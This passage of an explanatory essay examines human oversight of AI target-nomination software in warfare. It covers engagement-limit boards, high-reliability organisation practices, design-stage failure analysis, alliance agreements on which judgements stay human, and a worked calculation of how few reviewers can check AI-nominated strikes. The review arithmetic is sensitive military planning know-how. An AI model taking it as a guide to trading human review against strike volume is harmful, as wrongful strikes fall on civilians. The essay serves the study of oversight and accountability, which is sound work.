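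Having a board set the limits brings several people's judgements to bear on a decision that one person, or no one, will make later. To get the full benefit, board members should write down their proposed limits before discussing them. They could also test each package of limits against past incidents. A package that would have allowed fire on Iran Air Flight 655, which was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, needs another condition.

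Any limit covers only what the board foresaw, and an enemy who learns the limits can stay just outside them. Ships also have an easier problem than armies, since there are few civilians on the open sea and fast objects there are rarely harmless. The practice is plausible, but no published experiment compares ships that use mixed boards with ships whose captains set the limits alone.

### Making the whole organisation reliable

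Good limits and well-chosen operators achieve little if a warning never reaches the person who needs it. Dietterich argues that in high-risk uses, the people and the AI must together form a "high-reliability organization", because powerful technology magnifies both human mistakes and design errors.

The idea began as a reply to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that serious accidents are unavoidable in sufficiently complex systems. Other researchers then studied nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid to see how they avoided accidents. Dietterich lists five habits they found:

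- Staff study near misses, and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough.
- They seek several explanations for anything odd, which is why they hire varied people.
- A small group always follows the whole operation closely and checks whether known causes explain what the system is doing.
- Teams practise improvising when something surprises them.
- Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations, and reports of problems spread through the organisation instead of following a fixed path.

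The last habit might have helped at Minab, where an analyst's note about the school never reached the main database. According to Scharre, whom Dietterich cites, the US Navy adopted such practices on Aegis cruisers after the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner.

Dietterich also concludes that nobody should deploy AI where the organisation around it cannot be reliable. Police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events and caught 234 wanted people, but 2,451 of the system's alerts, or 91%, were false. A control room can have someone check each alert, but an officer with a body camera cannot do that while facing someone believed to be armed. By the same reasoning, software could nominate fixed targets for staff to review, but should not label strangers as hostile for a soldier under fire.

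More controversially, Dietterich wants the AI to watch its human colleagues for complacency or excessive similarity, and to halt operations when it finds them. A false alarm at a power plant means losing some electricity, but halting at the wrong moment in a battle can get people killed, and an enemy might learn to trigger the halt.

A force also needs to find weak points before they cause an accident. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a way to do this at the design stage. Analysts draw the person and the machine as two separate decision cycles and mark every point where one passes something to the other. At each point they go through a general list of failures, such as an output that changes with tiny changes in the input, or a person using the output for something its designers never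 intended. They adapt the list to the system, then trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

In an invented example, software advises an air traffic controller where to fit an unplanned landing into the queue. If the advice repeatedly takes too long to understand, the controller may start to ignore it or follow it without understanding it. These two mistakes need different remedies, and counting the software's errors would not reveal either one. Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns in how they accept advice, which could catch both.

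The paper reports no test of whether analysts find more failures with the framework than without it. The framework focuses on exchanges between people and machines, so analysts using it might have missed the unconnected record systems at Minab.

### Agreeing which judgements stay human

Governments can settle some of the division of work in advance. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, a War on the Rocks article that distinguishes whether a strike is lawful from whether it is wise, Summers (2026) urges Western allies to agree now which judgements will remain human. He thinks agreement will be harder once the software is fully part of their targeting. He makes a strategic case as well as a moral one, arguing that democracies will not outdo authoritarian states in unrestrained force and that their restraint helps to hold alliances together and keep public support for a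 war.

Summers wants armies to use the software for oversight too, rather than slow it down. It could find precedents, point out what might offend an ally, or act as a "live red team" that argues against each proposed strike. He also insists on records that investigators can follow. After an American strike in Kabul killed the wrong people in 2021, a review could reconstruct what the analysts saw and assumed. That would be impossible if software had nominated the target in a way nobody could trace. He would let the limits on AI change as it improves, though more for some kinds of judgement than others.

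The proposal is an argument without experimental support. The red team is its weakest part, because different models often make the same mistakes. If one model nominates a decoy as a target, a similar model reviewing the nomination may well agree. Allies may also find it easier to agree that a person must judge than to agree on how that person should judge. For example, American and Israeli officers gave different answers about how many civilian deaths a target could justify.

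A harder objection is that human judgement takes time. War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, argues that in high-intensity war, human delays will tend to severely degrade the performance of these systems. An alliance that reserves too many judgements for people may lose to an enemy that reserves none. But without an agreement, officers have to work out the standard for themselves. The Cove, an Australian Army website, points out that published Australian doctrine does not yet set a standard for a commander who authorises a strike on AI advice in under 90 seconds.

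### Five reviewers and a thousand targets

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets in a day, and five reviewers work eight hours each. If they review every target, one person can spend 2.4 minutes on each. If they review only the 200 targets the software rates as most doubtful, two people can independently spend six minutes each on each of those, but the other 800 go ahead without human review.

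Concentrating reviewers on the doubtful nominations could well prevent more mistakes. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong, and 30 of those are among the 200 doubtful ones. A reviewer catches 30% of wrong targets when spending 2.4 minutes on each nomination and 60% when spending six, and one objection stops a strike. If the reviewers check every nomination once, at 2.4 minutes each, they catch 15 wrong targets and 35 wrong strikes go ahead. If two reviewers each spend six minutes on every doubtful nomination instead, at least one of them has an 84% chance of catching each wrong target there. They catch about 25, and 25 wrong strikes go ahead. They also reject fewer valid targets, about 17 instead of 48 if each reading wrongly rejects 5% of them.

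The result depends on the earlier design choices. If the two reviewers always miss the same targets, the second reading adds nothing, and 32 wrong strikes go ahead. If the software chooses the doubtful group no better than chance, the group contains only ten of the 50 wrong targets, and about 42 wrong strikes go ahead, which is worse than if the reviewers looked at every target briefly. The plan does better than that brief look only if the doubtful group contains at least 18 of the wrong targets.

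Even when the plan works, the force strikes 25 wrong targets, 20 of which nobody has looked at. The commander could answer for the rule that allowed those strikes, but no one could tell a victim's family why a particular building had seemed to be a target. Anyone who demands that a person answer for each strike must reject the plan, even though it causes fewer wrongful deaths than the alternative.

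Giving each of the 800 a one-minute look and cutting the other readings to four minutes would satisfy the demand in the same 2,400 minutes, with a named reviewer for every strike. But a minute may be too short to find anything wrong, and the reviewer would be there mainly to take the blame. War on the Rocks (2026) cites contested reports that operators of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, spent little time on each proposed target. It warns that such pressure can make approval merely procedural.

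A better way out is to give every nomination two six-minute readings, which means either nominating less or taking longer:

| Arrangement | Strikes nobody reviewed | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in a day, one short reading each | 0 | 35 |
| 1,000 targets in a day, two long readings of the doubtful 200 | 800 | 25 |
| 200 targets in a day, two long readings each | 0 | 2 |
| 1,000 targets over five days, two long readings each | 0 | 8 |

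The last two rows assume that 5% of nominations are wrong, as before. Nominating only 200 targets gives up most of the day's strikes, so the commander has to decide which targets matter most. Spreading 1,000 targets over five days keeps them all on the list, but a mobile launcher may have moved by the time anyone reviews it. With 25 reviewers, the force could review all 1,000 in one day.

The force could also confine routing to work that does not kill anyone directly. Software could decide which pictures an analyst sees first, or which database entries are old enough to need rechecking, while people review every resulting target. A sorting mistake would then usually cause a delay or a missed target rather than a wrongful strike. It can still be deadly, because an enemy launcher that nobody looks at can fire. The reviewers would also have no more time than before, so the force would still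 have to limit its nominations to what they can read. Five reviewers can give each of 200 targets a day two proper readings, so a commander who wants 400 targets a day needs ten reviewers.
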